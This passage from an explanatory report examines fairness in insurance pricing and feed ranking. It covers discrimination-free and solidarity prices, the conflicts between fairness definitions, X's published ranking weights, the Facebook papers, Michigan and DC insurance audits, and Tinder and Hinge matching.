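Researchers even give different names to the same price. Zhang and colleagues call the average cost of people with the same permitted variables the solidarity price, because neighbors share the cost of their differences. Lindholm and colleagues call it the unawareness price and fault it for allowing proxies. Zhang and colleagues also define a scale between their two principles. Among people with the same permitted variables, the lowest premium divided by the highest must be at least α. At α = 0.8, someone in the cheaper group must pay at least $80 for every $100 that a neighbor in the other group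 pays. At α = 1, neighbors pay the same, but people in North still pay $480 and people in South $720. To close that gap, a regulator would have to treat area as a sensitive variable, which the framework allows.

### The discrimination-free price

Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*, propose a way to keep a useful rating factor while removing its use as a proxy. They start with the most accurate prediction available, which uses the protected attribute too. Call it μ(x, d), the expected claims of someone with permitted variables x in group d. An insurer that then drops the attribute from its model is in effect averaging these predictions over the groups:

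unawareness price at x = sum over d of μ(x, d) × P(d | x)

The weight P(d | x) is the share of group d among people with those permitted variables. In North the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and in South 0.2 and 0.8. The insurer never has to look up anyone's group, because the claims record already reflects the mix in each area. Proxy discrimination comes in through these weights, so Lindholm and colleagues replace them with weights that don't depend on x:

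discrimination-free price at x = sum over d of μ(x, d) × P\*(d)

*A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) treats each group's share of the whole portfolio as the most natural choice of weights. Each group makes up half of the portfolio here, so the price in both areas is 0.5 × $400 + 0.5 × $800 = $600.

The price is flat only because area has no effect of its own on claims. If heavier traffic in South added $100 to everyone's claims there, the unawareness prices would be $480 and $820, and the discrimination-free prices would be $600 and $700, with the $100 difference due to traffic. At the discrimination-free prices, the low-cost group would pay $620 on average and the high-cost group $680, because more of the high-cost group lives in South. A price can therefore be free of proxy discrimination and still fail demographic parity.

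The 2022 paper uses an invented health portfolio in which women make up 85% of smokers but only 30% of non-smokers, and women claim more than men with the same smoking habits. The unawareness price ignores sex and is based on predictions of 0.229 claims a year for a smoker and 0.176 for a non-smoker. Much of the difference arises because smokers are mostly women. The discrimination-free price averages the predictions for women and men using weights that don't depend on smoking, which gives 0.200 and 0.184. Women make 53.6% of the claims, but pay 47.8% of the total premiums under the unawareness price and 45.7% under the discrimination-free price.

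The new prices cover only 110.77 of the portfolio's 112 claims. The insurer can fix this by adding the same amount to every premium, by raising all premiums in proportion, or by shifting the weight on women from 44.8% to 48.3%. No correction is needed if the effects of the permitted variables and the protected attribute are additive, as in the North and South example.

Collecting the necessary data may be harder than doing the arithmetic. To calculate μ(x, d), the insurer has to know the protected attribute of at least some of its customers, and many would rather not tell an insurer their ethnicity. An insurer that refuses to collect the attribute cannot make the correction or easily find out whether it needs one. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) addresses customers' reluctance with a privacy technique that randomly scrambles their answers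 before the insurer gets them.

The method doesn't attempt to correct injustice between groups. Lindholm and colleagues note that if "woman" and "man" were swapped in the smoking example, the same formula would protect men. The method can even widen the gap between men's and women's average premiums. In an example from their 2024 paper, older customers cost more to insure and are mostly men. When age and sex are closely related, the gap is larger under the discrimination-free price than under the unawareness price.

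### Why the definitions conflict

When two groups cost different amounts to insure, no insurer can charge them the same average premium and have the same loss ratio for both. Suppose the low-cost group averages $400 in claims and pays an average premium of p, while the high-cost group averages $800 and pays q. Equal loss ratios require 400/p = 800/q, so q must be twice p, but equal premiums require q = p. A better model or more data would not remove the conflict, because it comes from the difference in costs. If everyone pays $600, the loss ratios are 0.67 and 1.33, which are further apart than under the area prices.

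| Pricing rule | Premium in North | Premium in South | Average paid by low-cost and high-cost groups | Loss ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge each group its own cost | $400 or $800 | $400 or $800 | $400 and $800 | 1 and 1 |
| Ignore group | $480 | $720 | $528 and $672 | 0.76 and 1.19 |
| Discrimination-free | $600 | $600 | $600 and $600 | 0.67 and 1.33 |
| Use area to equalize loss ratios | $267 | $933 | $400 and $800 | 1 and 1 |

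The last row shows the premiums if a regulator requires equal loss ratios but forbids the insurer to use group. The insurer can comply by giving more weight to the proxy. Each group then pays its own cost on average, but a low-cost customer in South pays $933 for expected claims of $400, and a high-cost customer in North pays $267 for expected claims of $800. If the areas were mixed 60/40 instead, the premium in North would have to be minus $400.

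Hansen, Weber and Wüthrich (2026), in *Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing*, study the general case, in which an insurer sorts customers into classes and then moves money between them without changing the average premium. The paper works out which average effects on the protected groups are possible, and how far individual premiums must depart from individual risk to achieve them. The answer depends on how the groups are spread across the classes, as the change from 80/20 to 60/40 shows. Hansen and colleagues measure the departure by the average squared difference between premium and expected cost. The square root of that average is $160 when the insurer ignores group, $200 at the flat price and $267 in the last row.

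Conflicts of this kind are well known from work on risk scores. In 2016 Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan studied scores for yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. One natural demand is calibration, which means that about 30% of the people with a score of 30% should have the outcome, whichever group they belong to. Another is that the average score should be the same in both groups among people who have the outcome, and also among people who don't. Kleinberg and his colleagues proved that no score can meet all these demands unless the groups have the outcome equally often or the score predicts perfectly.

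Claims are amounts of money, so proofs about yes-or-no outcomes don't automatically apply to them, but a related result has a short proof. The insurance version of calibration is predictive parity, which requires that among people who pay the same premium, claims don't depend on group. Suppose a set of premiums meets both this test and the strict form of demographic parity. A group's average claims are its average claims at each premium, weighted by the share of its members who pay that premium. Demographic parity makes the shares equal across groups and predictive parity makes the average claims at each premium equal, so the groups must have the same average claims overall. If they don't, the premiums fail at least one test. The argument about loss ratios is simpler because it needs only group averages, but both impossibilities come from the difference in costs between groups.

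Demographic parity and the absence of proxy discrimination can hold together, as they do at $600, but neither implies the other. Lindholm and colleagues proved this in 2024 with an example in which claims depend on a permitted variable, X₁, and the protected attribute. A second permitted variable, X₂, has no effect on claims but helps to predict the attribute. The unawareness price, measured from the average, is X₁ − X₂, which satisfies demographic parity even though X₂ is in the formula only as a proxy. The discrimination-free price, 2X₁, leaves X₂ out and fails demographic parity.

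A rule requiring demographic parity could also treat competing insurers differently. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the average claim depends only on a permitted factor, but that factor is slightly correlated with the protected attribute among one company's customers. Strict demographic parity would bar that company from using the factor, while a rival whose customers showed no correlation could keep using it. This is a strong objection to demographic parity as a rule for individual companies, though a government could still care about what groups pay across the whole market.

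Researchers increasingly look for compromises among the definitions. Boonen and colleagues used a search method to balance accuracy against three kinds of fairness. In their tests, a machine learning model called XGBoost predicted claims more accurately than conventional regression but widened the disparities. Miao and Pesenti (2026), in *Discrimination-Insensitive Pricing*, look for prices that don't respond to small changes in a protected attribute. Such a price may not exist when there are several protected attributes, so they find one for each attribute and merge the results. These methods can show a regulator the trade-offs of a choice, but the regulator still has to make it. Côté, Côté and Charpentier (2026) complain that fairness measures from machine learning often use abstract units that hide the real consequences. A gap stated in dollars, such as $144 a year, is easier to debate.

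### Factors that people choose, and factors that cause claims

Whether the high-cost group should pay more may depend on why it costs more. Actuarial fairness requires only that a rating factor predict claims, but many people also want the factor to cause the claims, or to be something the customer chose. A factor can meet one of these extra conditions without meeting the other. For example, an inherited disease causes medical bills but nobody chooses it, whereas customers choose their brand of phone, which might predict car accidents without causing any.

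The discrimination-free price has a causal interpretation if the protected attribute affects both the permitted variables and the claims, and no hidden factor affects both. The price, weighted by the portfolio's own group shares, then equals the average claims that would result from setting everyone's permitted variables to x and leaving their group unchanged. Moving a customer from North to South would not alter their claims, so the price is $600 in both places. Lindholm and colleagues compare two more realistic factors. Native language may do little in a pricing model except stand in for ethnicity. Diabetes also correlates with ethnicity in some places, but it raises health costs directly, so their method keeps it as a factor and removes only its use as a proxy for ethnicity.

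The causal interpretation is hard to verify. Lindholm and colleagues (2024) give the example of a driver's health and state of mind, which may affect accidents but which insurers cannot observe. They also note that associations between variables often come from the mix of customers an insurer happens to have. They therefore define proxy discrimination without causal assumptions. This seems sensible for an insurer with fifty rating factors, though it does not establish whether a factor that passes their test has any causal effect.

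Knowing that a factor causes claims would answer the complaint that it is only a proxy, but not the complaint about solidarity. Type 1 diabetes causes claims, but a customer who has it did nothing to bring it on and should not have to bear the whole cost alone just because the link is causal. Whether customers chose the factor is more relevant to solidarity, partly because of incentives. If hard braking leads to accidents, charging for it may persuade people to brake more gently, whereas charging for age prevents no accidents. Charging for phone brands would persuade some customers to change phones without making them safer, and phone brand would then predict claims less well. The case for charging is therefore strongest when a factor is both chosen and causal, and weakest when it is neither. Many factors are in between, such as the mileage of someone who cannot afford to live near work.

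Better data can sometimes remove the problem of proxies. If a record of someone's driving contained everything that links sex to accidents, knowing their sex would not improve the prediction. Lindholm and colleagues show that the most accurate price, the unawareness price and the discrimination-free price are then the same. Men and women might still pay different amounts on average if they drove differently.

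### When low-cost customers leave

The main practical objection to solidarity is adverse selection. Customers who cost less than they pay leave or buy less cover, which raises the average cost of those who remain. If the insurer charges everyone $600 and half of the low-cost group gives up its insurance, the remaining 750 customers cost an average of $667. If the insurer then raises its premium to $667 and the rest of the low-cost group gives up its insurance too, the high-cost group pays $800, as it would have under actuarial fairness, and the low-cost group has no cover.

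A competitor can also draw customers away without knowing anyone's group. It could offer $500 in North, where people cost $480 on average, and take both groups. The first insurer would be left with South, where it collects $600 for claims of $720. The unawareness prices are harder to undercut because they cover costs in each area separately. The method of Zhang and colleagues also requires people with the same permitted variables to jointly cover their own costs.

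Lindholm and colleagues acknowledge that their price could lead to adverse selection but leave its economic effects for others to study. The severity of the problem depends on what choices customers and competitors have. If the law requires every insurer to use discrimination-free prices, no rival can offer $500 in North. If it also requires everyone to buy cover, the low-cost group cannot leave. Gen Re, a reinsurer (a company that insures insurers), accepts that broad sharing works when everyone participates and nobody can influence the size of the benefit. It says American Social Security disability insurance comes close to meeting these conditions, but argues that individual life insurance is different because people decide whether to buy it and how much. Car insurance has features of both, since most drivers must have liability cover but can drop optional protection for their own cars.

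Risk equalization addresses the remaining incentive to pick customers by having insurers with cheaper customers compensate insurers with more expensive ones. In the example, an insurer that covered only North would pay $120 a head into a fund, and one that covered only South would receive $120 a head. Both would then break even at a premium of $600. Ireland combines a scheme like this with uniform premiums within each private health plan, although private health insurance is voluntary there. Boonen and colleagues warn that a weak equalization scheme may reduce fairness across the market.

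These replies answer the objection that solidarity cannot work. Advocates of actuarial fairness can still object that a low-cost customer who cannot leave pays $200 a year more than their expected claims. Supporters of solidarity regard that $200 as a contribution to a shared risk, much like a tax. Compulsory cover makes such contributions possible, but people who think them unfair will probably object even more when nobody can refuse to pay.

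### From predicted cost to the price charged

Most of this research treats the premium as predicted cost, perhaps with a correction. Insurers may then apply price optimization. Suppose an insurer calculates a fair premium of $600 for everyone but finds that people in South compare fewer quotes. It adds 5% in North and 20% in South, which raises the premiums to $630 and $720. The low-cost group now pays $648 on average and the high-cost group $702. Area has become a proxy again, this time for willingness to pay, even though the cost model is free of proxy discrimination. A regulator who watched only loss ratios would see an improvement, because the two groups' ratios have moved closer together, from 0.67 and 1.33 to 0.62 and 1.14.

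Requiring equal final prices doesn't solve this either. The Actuaries Institute, a professional body in Australia, points out that if a lower-risk group is also less likely to shop around, insurers can charge it a higher markup over cost. People in that group then pay the same as everyone else but get a worse deal. Comparing loss ratios would reveal this, but requiring them to be equal would mean accepting unequal premiums.

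*Learning Fair Demand Models* (2026) distinguishes two points at which a seller could impose fairness: when it estimates how customers respond to prices, and when it sets the prices. *Welfare implications of fair and accountable insurance pricing* traces pricing from claims to final premiums in two French car insurance datasets, with gender as the protected attribute, and also considers bans on price optimization. In UNSW BusinessThink's *A four-step framework*, Fei Huang argues that a fair cost model does not guarantee a fair final price. Her economic modeling also suggests that losing less than 1% of predictive accuracy can cut an insurer's profit by 3% to more than 4%, and that some customers gain and others lose even when the average effect on customers looks small. These figures depend on the model's assumptions about how customers and insurers respond. But an insurer that expected such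 losses would have a strong incentive to recover them through markups, which an outsider who examined only its cost model would miss.

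## What published code, insurers' filings and internal documents show

Reading an algorithm's rules, if they are available, is a first step in finding out what it promotes. Many US states require insurers to file their pricing rules with a regulator, and the public can usually read the filings. Social media companies and dating services face much weaker requirements. Most of what outsiders know about their rules comes from documents that the companies chose to publish, employees leaked, or a law or court forced the companies to release.

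### X's published code

Twitter, now X, first published part of its ranking code in 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought the company. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*, an analysis by CSMaP, a research center at New York University, points out that the release lacked the trained models and the data. But an accompanying file gave weights for the main reactions. A like counted for half as much as a retweet, a reply for 27 times as much, and a reply that the tweet's author answered for 75 times as much.

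Musk promised regular updates, but X made few. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* mentions an early change to the weights, and a forum thread started by mxstbr, *Source code for the X recommendation algorithm*, points to an update around September 2025, after a gap of more than two years. Social Media Today's *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (2026) says X never made any updates, which is a slight overstatement.

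In January 2026 X published the code of a newer system. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) quotes Musk's promise to release all the code that recommends posts and advertisements, and to repeat this every four weeks. The ranking weights appeared to be missing, as the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* noted. X issued an update on May 15 and then, on August 13, the latest major release, which finally included the weights. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, lists the main ones:

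| What the viewer might do | Weight |
|---|---|
| Open a photo or video | 0.05 |
| Follow a link to another site | 0.2 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Reply, quote, or send in a private message | 5 |
| Copy the post's link to share it | 20 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
| Tap "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −234 |

With these weights, post A from the earlier example (a 0.10 chance of a like and 0.02 of a reply) scores 0.15, and post B (0.04 and 0.06) scores 0.32. A 1-in-1,000 chance that the viewer would report B would lower its score by 0.234 points and put A ahead. But X's engineers write in the code that a report is, on average, more than a thousand times less likely than a like. If B's chance of a report were a thousandth of its chance of a like, B would lose only about 0.01 points and stay well ahead. Readers therefore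 can't infer from the size of the penalty how often the feed promotes posts that upset people.

X adjusts the score further after adding up the terms. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, whose author used AI to help read the code, describes several of these adjustments. The code multiplies the score of an author's second post in a feed by 0.625 and the third by about 0.44, down to a floor of 0.25. It multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow by 0.75. It can also lift one little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around fifteenth place. If two people follow each other, the reply weight for their original posts rises from 5 to 20, which would take post B from 0.32 to 1.22. Someone at X chose that fourfold increase, and outsiders can now dispute it.

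They can also read most of the rules for hiding posts. X runs 26 more checks on a post when the viewer doesn't follow its author, including a spam filter designed to catch more spam even if that means more false alarms. If a post fails one of these checks, its author may keep getting reactions from followers while strangers stop seeing the post. Some users would call this shadowbanning (limiting a post's reach without telling its author). The code also contains a filter for Brazil's 2026 elections, with the relevant law quoted above it, so not all of the feed's goals were chosen by X.

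According to *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the August release, X left out the trained numbers inside Phoenix (the model that predicts each viewer's reactions), the prompts for an AI component called Grox, the code that assembles a user's history, and several cutoffs for how severe a problem must be before a rule applies. X also left out the advertising auction, despite Musk's promise in January.

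Without Phoenix's trained numbers, a reader of the code can see that a reply has a weight of 5 but not why one post gets a 0.06 chance of a reply and another gets 0.02. The trained numbers alone would not explain the difference either, because the predictions also depend on each user's history. The code contains no instruction to favor anger, yet a study described in Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) found that the feed wrongly treats outrage as interest.

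Outsiders also cannot confirm that X runs the code it publishes. Several readers made this objection under Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, and one expected the general code to be genuine but not the "levers" that staff can adjust. Musk seems to accept that this is a problem. In July, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026), he promised to publish X's entire codebase after a security review and invite outside reviewers to check that it matches what the company runs. That would be much better evidence than the code alone, but the reviewers would have to keep repeating the check. On October 20, Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reported that he had announced two more changes to the ranking, so the August weights may already be out of date. Graham, a communication researcher at Queensland University of Technology, argues that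 governments should require transparency instead of taking platforms at their word.

### What Facebook's staff found

The leaked Facebook papers describe a ranking system less completely than X's code does, but they also include what the company's own staff found when they looked at the results, which code cannot show. Frances Haugen, a former product manager, copied the documents and gave them to journalists and the US government in 2021.

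*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, Wall Street Journal, 2021) describes the internal point system behind "meaningful social interactions," the metric that Facebook added to its feed in 2018. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text earned five, and a substantial comment or a reshare with text earned thirty. Facebook then adjusted the points according to the relationship between the people involved.

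Without those adjustments, a post with 40 likes and one substantial comment would earn 70 points. A post with 10 likes and four such comments would earn 130, even if the commenters were insulting one another.

Facebook's researchers warned that reshared material contained an unusual amount of misinformation, toxicity and violence. Political parties in Europe told the company that the change had pushed them toward more negative posts. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from half to 80%. Parties have an obvious reason to blame Facebook for their tone, but the estimate describes an effect that nobody could have seen from the point values alone, since it came from people learning what the feed promoted and writing their posts accordingly.

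The papers also show that staff proposed to stop boosting posts that the model predicted long chains of people would reshare. Facebook did this for political and health content, but according to an internal message from 2020, Mark Zuckerberg did not want to extend the change if it would materially reduce "meaningful social interactions", a metric Facebook had introduced to improve the feed.

Changes that reduced harmful content may sometimes have lowered users' activity less than managers feared. Merrill and Oremus (2021) report in the Washington Post's *Five Points for Anger, One for a 'Like'* that Facebook gradually reduced the weight of the angry emoji and set it to zero in 2020. Its data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, while their activity on Facebook did not fall. Facebook replied to the Journal that political divisions had been growing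 for decades before its platform existed. That is a fair objection to blaming the ranking change for polarization in general, but it doesn't address the finding about the angry emoji.

Haugen chose which documents to copy, and journalists chose which to describe, so the papers may overrepresent worried staff. Still, the emoji finding came from the company's own data, and someone reading the 2018 weights could only have guessed at it.

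### Michigan's insurance filings

Insurers' filings contain exact numbers, but they are so long that few people read them. In 2024 The Markup, a nonprofit newsroom, and Outlier Media of Detroit reviewed more than 52,000 pages of filings from the seven largest personal car insurers in Michigan. A 2019 state law had banned prices based on zip code, credit score, sex, marital status, home ownership, education or occupation, but it still let insurers group drivers by "territory."

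The reporters listed hundreds of rating factors by hand. For each insurer, they combined only the factors that depend on the customer's address, which gave a relative price for every part of the state. These prices show how much an address raises or lowers a bill compared with other addresses, but they cannot be used to calculate anyone's actual bill. The reporters then compared the prices with census data on where Black and White residents live. They had to leave out Progressive and Auto-Owners, whose custom maps did not match census areas well enough, so the results on race cover five insurers.

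On average across those five insurers, nearly two-thirds of Black residents lived in the insurer's most expensive fifth of the state. The cheapest areas were 87% White on average. State Farm had the largest gap, with a location adjustment for a 97% Black part of Detroit's Morningside neighborhood that was nearly seven times the one for Saline Township, about an hour's drive away. At Allstate, moving from a mostly White area to a mostly Black one raised the price by 40% on average, which is also the most that Allstate's tracking program, Drivewise, can add for terrible driving.

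The evidence is stronger for some insurers than for others. At Auto Club and Citizens, more than half of Black residents but only about 7% of White residents lived in the areas with the highest adjustments. At Allstate, Liberty Mutual and State Farm, the reporters' test for a statewide correlation between race and price was inconclusive, although the most expensive areas were disproportionately Black. The reporters explain that the test gives little weight to outliers, and Detroit is an extreme one. Detroit accounts for only part of the disparity, since about half of the Black residents elsewhere in Michigan also lived in the most expensive territories of every insurer in the analysis.

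The filings also show that the bans changed much less than the list of banned factors would suggest. After the law took effect, Allstate replaced its zip codes with a grid of small squares. Where the price changed sharply between neighboring squares, 84% of the borders followed the Census Bureau's approximation of zip codes, compared with 55% that followed census tracts. The ban on credit scores still allowed insurers to use credit-based insurance scores, and the reporters found no insurer using credit scores in the older filings they examined.

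Insurers mostly defended their prices as a reflection of cost. Auto Club pointed to crowded city roads, which lead to more crashes. But the racial gap remained when the reporters looked only at each insurer's most densely populated territories, so density cannot be the whole explanation. In Auto Club's densest areas, more than 70% of Black residents lived in the most expensive parts, compared with about 25% of White residents.

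Citizens' parent company, Hanover, called the analysis "fundamentally flawed" because it left out what claims cost in each place, and Allstate made the same complaint. The insurers are right that the filings study cannot show whether Detroit drivers pay more than their expected losses. It tests whether Black and White residents live in areas with different prices, which bears on demographic parity. Testing for equal loss ratios would require claims data. ProPublica used such data in four states, and the District of Columbia's insurance regulator used them in its own study, with different results. The filings study also counts residents rather than customers, and by one estimate 60% of Detroit drivers had no insurance before the reform.

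Michigan's regulator replied that it had reviewed and approved every one of these pricing systems, raising an average of nine objections per filing. The prices were legal, and the dispute is over whether the law requires enough of insurers.

### Age, credit and zip code in Illinois

ORCAA took a simpler approach in *Auto Insurance Rates*. It used the Illinois Secretary of State's tables to compare factors at different points on the same scale. The comparison includes the two types of insurance that Illinois requires, for injuries and for damage to other people's property.

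| Comparison | Injury cover | Property damage cover |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers aged 70–74 and 55–59 | 1.18 times | 1.22 times |
| Drivers aged 80–84 and 55–59 | 1.72 times | 1.71 times |
| Worst and best credit category, across six insurers | 1.37 to 2.77 times | 1.31 to 2.04 times |
| Zip codes in Harvey and Warsaw | 2.57 times | 1.67 times |

Insurers' surcharges for bad credit vary widely. For injury cover, one insurer adds 37% and another adds 177%. One might expect similar surcharges if bad credit predicted claims in some fixed way, but the insurers may have different customers or define their worst credit category differently. Either way, a driver with poor credit has a strong reason to compare quotes.

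The zip code comparison is much weaker evidence about race. Harvey is 94% nonwhite and Warsaw is 6% nonwhite, but ORCAA chose them because their factors are among the highest and lowest in the state. Two places out of about 1,400 cannot establish a pattern, so the Michigan reporters' statewide method is better. ORCAA's sources for the age and credit factors also don't include State Farm, although several of the drivers ORCAA quotes complained about that company.

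Because the factors multiply, a 70-year-old in Harvey would pay about twice as much for property damage cover as an otherwise identical 55-year-old in Warsaw (1.22 × 1.67 = 2.04). ORCAA thinks customers would find a factor fairer if they could control it or if it clearly related to safety. But the study has no claims data, so Hanover's objection applies here too. Older drivers may well cost more to insure, and the tables cannot show whether a 72% surcharge for an 80-year-old is too high or too low.

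### Allstate's plan for Maryland

A filing can also show that an insurer wants to charge for something other than risk. In *Suckers List*, an investigation with Consumer Reports, Varner and Sankin (2020) examined a plan that Allstate had submitted to Maryland's insurance regulator several years earlier. Allstate told the regulator that its existing prices no longer matched its customers' risks. It had calculated new prices but proposed to move customers only part of the way toward them.

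The reporters analyzed records of more than 90,000 customers to see how much each customer's price would change. Most customers whose prices were too low would face an increase of no more than 5%, but some of those who already paid the most could face an increase of up to 20%. Customers whose prices were too high would get a cut of at most 0.5%.

Two hypothetical Allstate customers have new risk-based prices 25% above what they pay now. The first customer's price would rise from $1,000 to $1,050, while the second's could rise from $4,000 to $4,800. A third customer, who pays $1,000 but has a risk-based price of $800, would still be charged $995. Predicted claims don't explain these differences, because the risk-based prices already account for those claims. The more likely explanation is that Allstate charges by willingness to pay, assuming that people who already spend a lot on insurance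 will accept higher prices.

Allstate declined to answer the reporters' detailed questions. Maryland had rejected the plan as discriminatory, so these customers never paid the proposed prices. The case is good evidence of what Allstate proposed and of what a regulator can stop when it sees both the risk-based price and the final one. Someone with only the list of rating factors would probably have missed the problem.

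### What Tinder and Hinge say

Dating companies have published nothing as detailed as X's weights or an insurer's rate tables. Tinder's fullest account is a 2019 blog post, *Powering Tinder*. The company once gave each user a desirability rating modeled on Elo scores in chess, in which a like from a highly rated person counted for more. It says it has dropped this system and now prioritizes people who are active on the app, especially those active at the same time as the user. It also considers distance, age and gender preferences, and adjusts its suggestions as people like or reject one another.

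Tinder also says it doesn't store users' race or income. Even if that's true, its recommendations could still depend on race, because people's choices can act as a proxy for it, as at Netflix. To check, an outsider would need to know which users Tinder showed to whom, in what order, and how the users would describe their own race.

Hinge has been more specific about one feature, "Most Compatible," which suggests a single person to each user. In 2018 the company said it used the Gale–Shapley algorithm, which pairs two groups of people who have ranked each other. Each member of one group proposes to their first choice. Everyone in the other group keeps the best proposal so far and rejects the rest. Those who were rejected then propose to their next choice, and the process repeats until no proposals remain. In the final pairing, no two people would both prefer each other to the partners they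 got.

This guarantee applies only to the rankings that go into the algorithm. Hinge's users have never ranked all the other users, so the company has to predict their rankings, with a model it has not published. If the model wrongly predicts that someone prefers partners of their own race, Gale–Shapley will produce a stable set of pairs from the wrong preferences. The method also tends to favor whichever group makes the proposals, so how Hinge assigns that role can affect which users get the matches they prefer.

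Hinge said that users were eight times more likely to go on a date with a "Most Compatible" suggestion than with other people on the app. Outsiders cannot check this figure without Hinge's records. Even if it is correct, the label could account for part of the difference, since people may take more interest in someone the app has called their most compatible match.

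## Audits of premiums from quotes and policy records

An insurer's filing contains its pricing rules but doesn't show what different groups of customers pay or claim. Auditors can invent a customer and compare the quotes that person gets at hundreds of addresses. Auditors with a regulator's powers can also make insurers hand over records of what real customers paid and claimed.

An audit of quotes keeps the customer the same, so any difference in one insurer's prices comes from the address. An audit of policy records compares real customers, who also differ in age, car, credit history and driving record, so it picks up the effects of all these at once. In Washington, DC, insurers may not vary car premiums by territory, so quotes for one driver at every address in the city should show no difference between Black and White neighborhoods. But the regulator's records show that Black drivers pay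 over $300 a year more than White drivers.

### What drivers in Washington paid

The District of Columbia's Department of Insurance, Securities and Banking (DISB) set out to test whether car insurance rating factors that each look harmless could together raise prices for one racial group. It required every company that sold personal car insurance in the District to supply records for 2019 to 2021, and hired ORCAA, Cathy O'Neil's auditing firm, to analyze them. There were 23 insurers, according to the letter released with the draft report (DISB, 2024). DISB had already approved all the rates under study, and had examined some insurers' pricing models without finding any factor that would directly introduce bias.

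DISB's *Report on Market Conduct Examination*, finalized later in 2024, covers policies for one driver and one car, which make up about 64% of the District's car policies. Insurers don't record race, so ORCAA inferred it from names and addresses. The average annual premium was $705 for White drivers, $722 for Asian and Pacific Islander drivers, $849 for Hispanic drivers and $1,031 for Black drivers. On average, Black drivers paid $326, or 46%, more than White drivers.

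ORCAA then used regression to see how much of this gap other differences could account for. The first version predicts the premium from race alone:

premium = a + b × Black + similar terms for the other groups + error

"Black" is 1 for a Black driver and 0 for anyone else, so b is the gap between Black and White drivers. Adding the driver's age to the equation makes b an estimate of the gap between Black and White drivers of the same age, and each further factor works the same way. ORCAA added nine factors: the driver's age, sex, marital status and driving record, the age of the car and whether it was new, the coverage limits, the policy year, and any earlier lapse in cover. The gap fell from $325 to $271 (the $1 difference from the first figure is presumably due to rounding), so the nine factors together account for about a sixth of it.

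The $271 gap does not measure discrimination. Insurers calculate premiums mechanically and don't use race, so a regression that included every rating factor in every company's plan would in principle explain the whole gap. ORCAA lacked several important factors, including credit-based insurance scores, the value of the car, and the discounts for owning a home, buying several policies from one company or paying for a year in advance. It expects some of these to explain part of the gap, but that would not settle whether they justify it.

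Some of the controls were also rough. Insurers code driving histories in so many ways that ORCAA reduced them to three categories, one of which includes both drivers with one minor violation and drivers with three at-fault accidents. ORCAA also couldn't see claims made before 2019 or with another insurer. It estimated from renewals that a claim raises the next premium by about $30. Since more than 80% of drivers in every group had no claims, DISB concluded that past claims could explain little of the gap. DISB probably underestimated their effect, because the $30 is the increase at a single renewal among drivers who had paid the same premium the year before, and earlier claims had already raised that premium.

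DISB also collected about 2.6 million records of quotes, which showed much the same racial differences as the premiums. Agents' quotes were lower than those from other channels, such as websites, and showed a smaller racial gap, but Black customers were less likely to use an agent. Some people DISB consulted thought agents might be helping customers find discounts. DISB treats these results as preliminary, but they suggest that an auditor who only reads rate tables or collects quotes from one website could miss differences between sales channels.

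### Equal premiums or equal loss ratios

ORCAA could match premiums with claims for 237,595 policies from 2019 and 2020. The last column of the table is premiums minus losses. Dollar amounts are rounded.

| Inferred race | Average premium | Average losses | Loss ratio | Premium minus losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | $710 | $256 | 0.36 | $453 |
| Asian and Pacific Islander | $735 | $280 | 0.38 | $455 |
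| Hispanic | $859 | $370 | 0.43 | $489 |
| Black | $1,024 | $612 | 0.60 | $413 |

Black drivers paid 1.44 times as much in premiums as White drivers, but insurers paid out 2.38 times as much on Black drivers' claims. Black drivers therefore paid too much if fairness means equal average premiums, but too little if it means equal loss ratios.

Insurers would have to cut the average premium for Black drivers from $1,024 to $710 to match the White average, which would raise the loss ratio for Black drivers from 0.60 to 0.86. To equalize loss ratios instead, they could raise the Black average to about $1,690, which would match the White loss ratio of 0.36, or lower the White average to about $430. If the two groups were the same size and insurers had to collect the same total, equal premiums would be $867 each, while equal loss ratios would require about $1,222 from Black drivers and $512 from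 White drivers. The actual premiums lie between these two solutions, so moving them closer to one would move them further from the other.

The loss ratios alone do not show that White drivers subsidize Black drivers, because some of an insurer's costs, such as billing, are about the same for every policy and take up a larger share of a small premium. If insurers charged $430 per policy on top of expected claims, White drivers would pay $686 and Black drivers $1,042, fairly close to what they did pay. Other costs, such as commissions, rise with the premium, so the right comparison is probably somewhere between the last two columns.

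Insurers saw the study as a vindication. In a statement reported by Carrier Management, the American Property Casualty Insurance Association argued that the groups with the highest premiums also crashed, claimed and cost insurers the most. The table supports the point about losses, since the four groups rank in the same order by premiums and by losses.

Consumer advocates pay more attention to factors that have little to do with driving, such as credit scores. The Consumer Federation of America's *Comments on Unintentional Bias in Private Passenger Auto Insurance Report* (2024) cites the group's own national figures, in which drivers with perfect records paid an average of $470 a year with excellent credit and $1,012 with poor credit. If Black drivers have lower credit scores on average, some of them pay more than White drivers with the same record. Higher losses for Black drivers as a group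 do little to justify charging more to someone who has never had an accident.

DISB's own position is harder to follow. Its report states that there is "no evidence" that Black and Hispanic drivers are riskier behind the wheel, although it found that they had more violations and at-fault accidents on record and higher losses. To explain the difference, DISB suggests that wealthier drivers can pay for small repairs without making a claim, are more likely to park off the street, and tend to live where the roads are better. It adds that police may stop some drivers more than others. These explanations could well be true, but an insurer has to pay a claim whether the cause was bad driving or a badly lit street. They are better reasons to share the cost or fix the streets than to think insurers have misjudged the cost.

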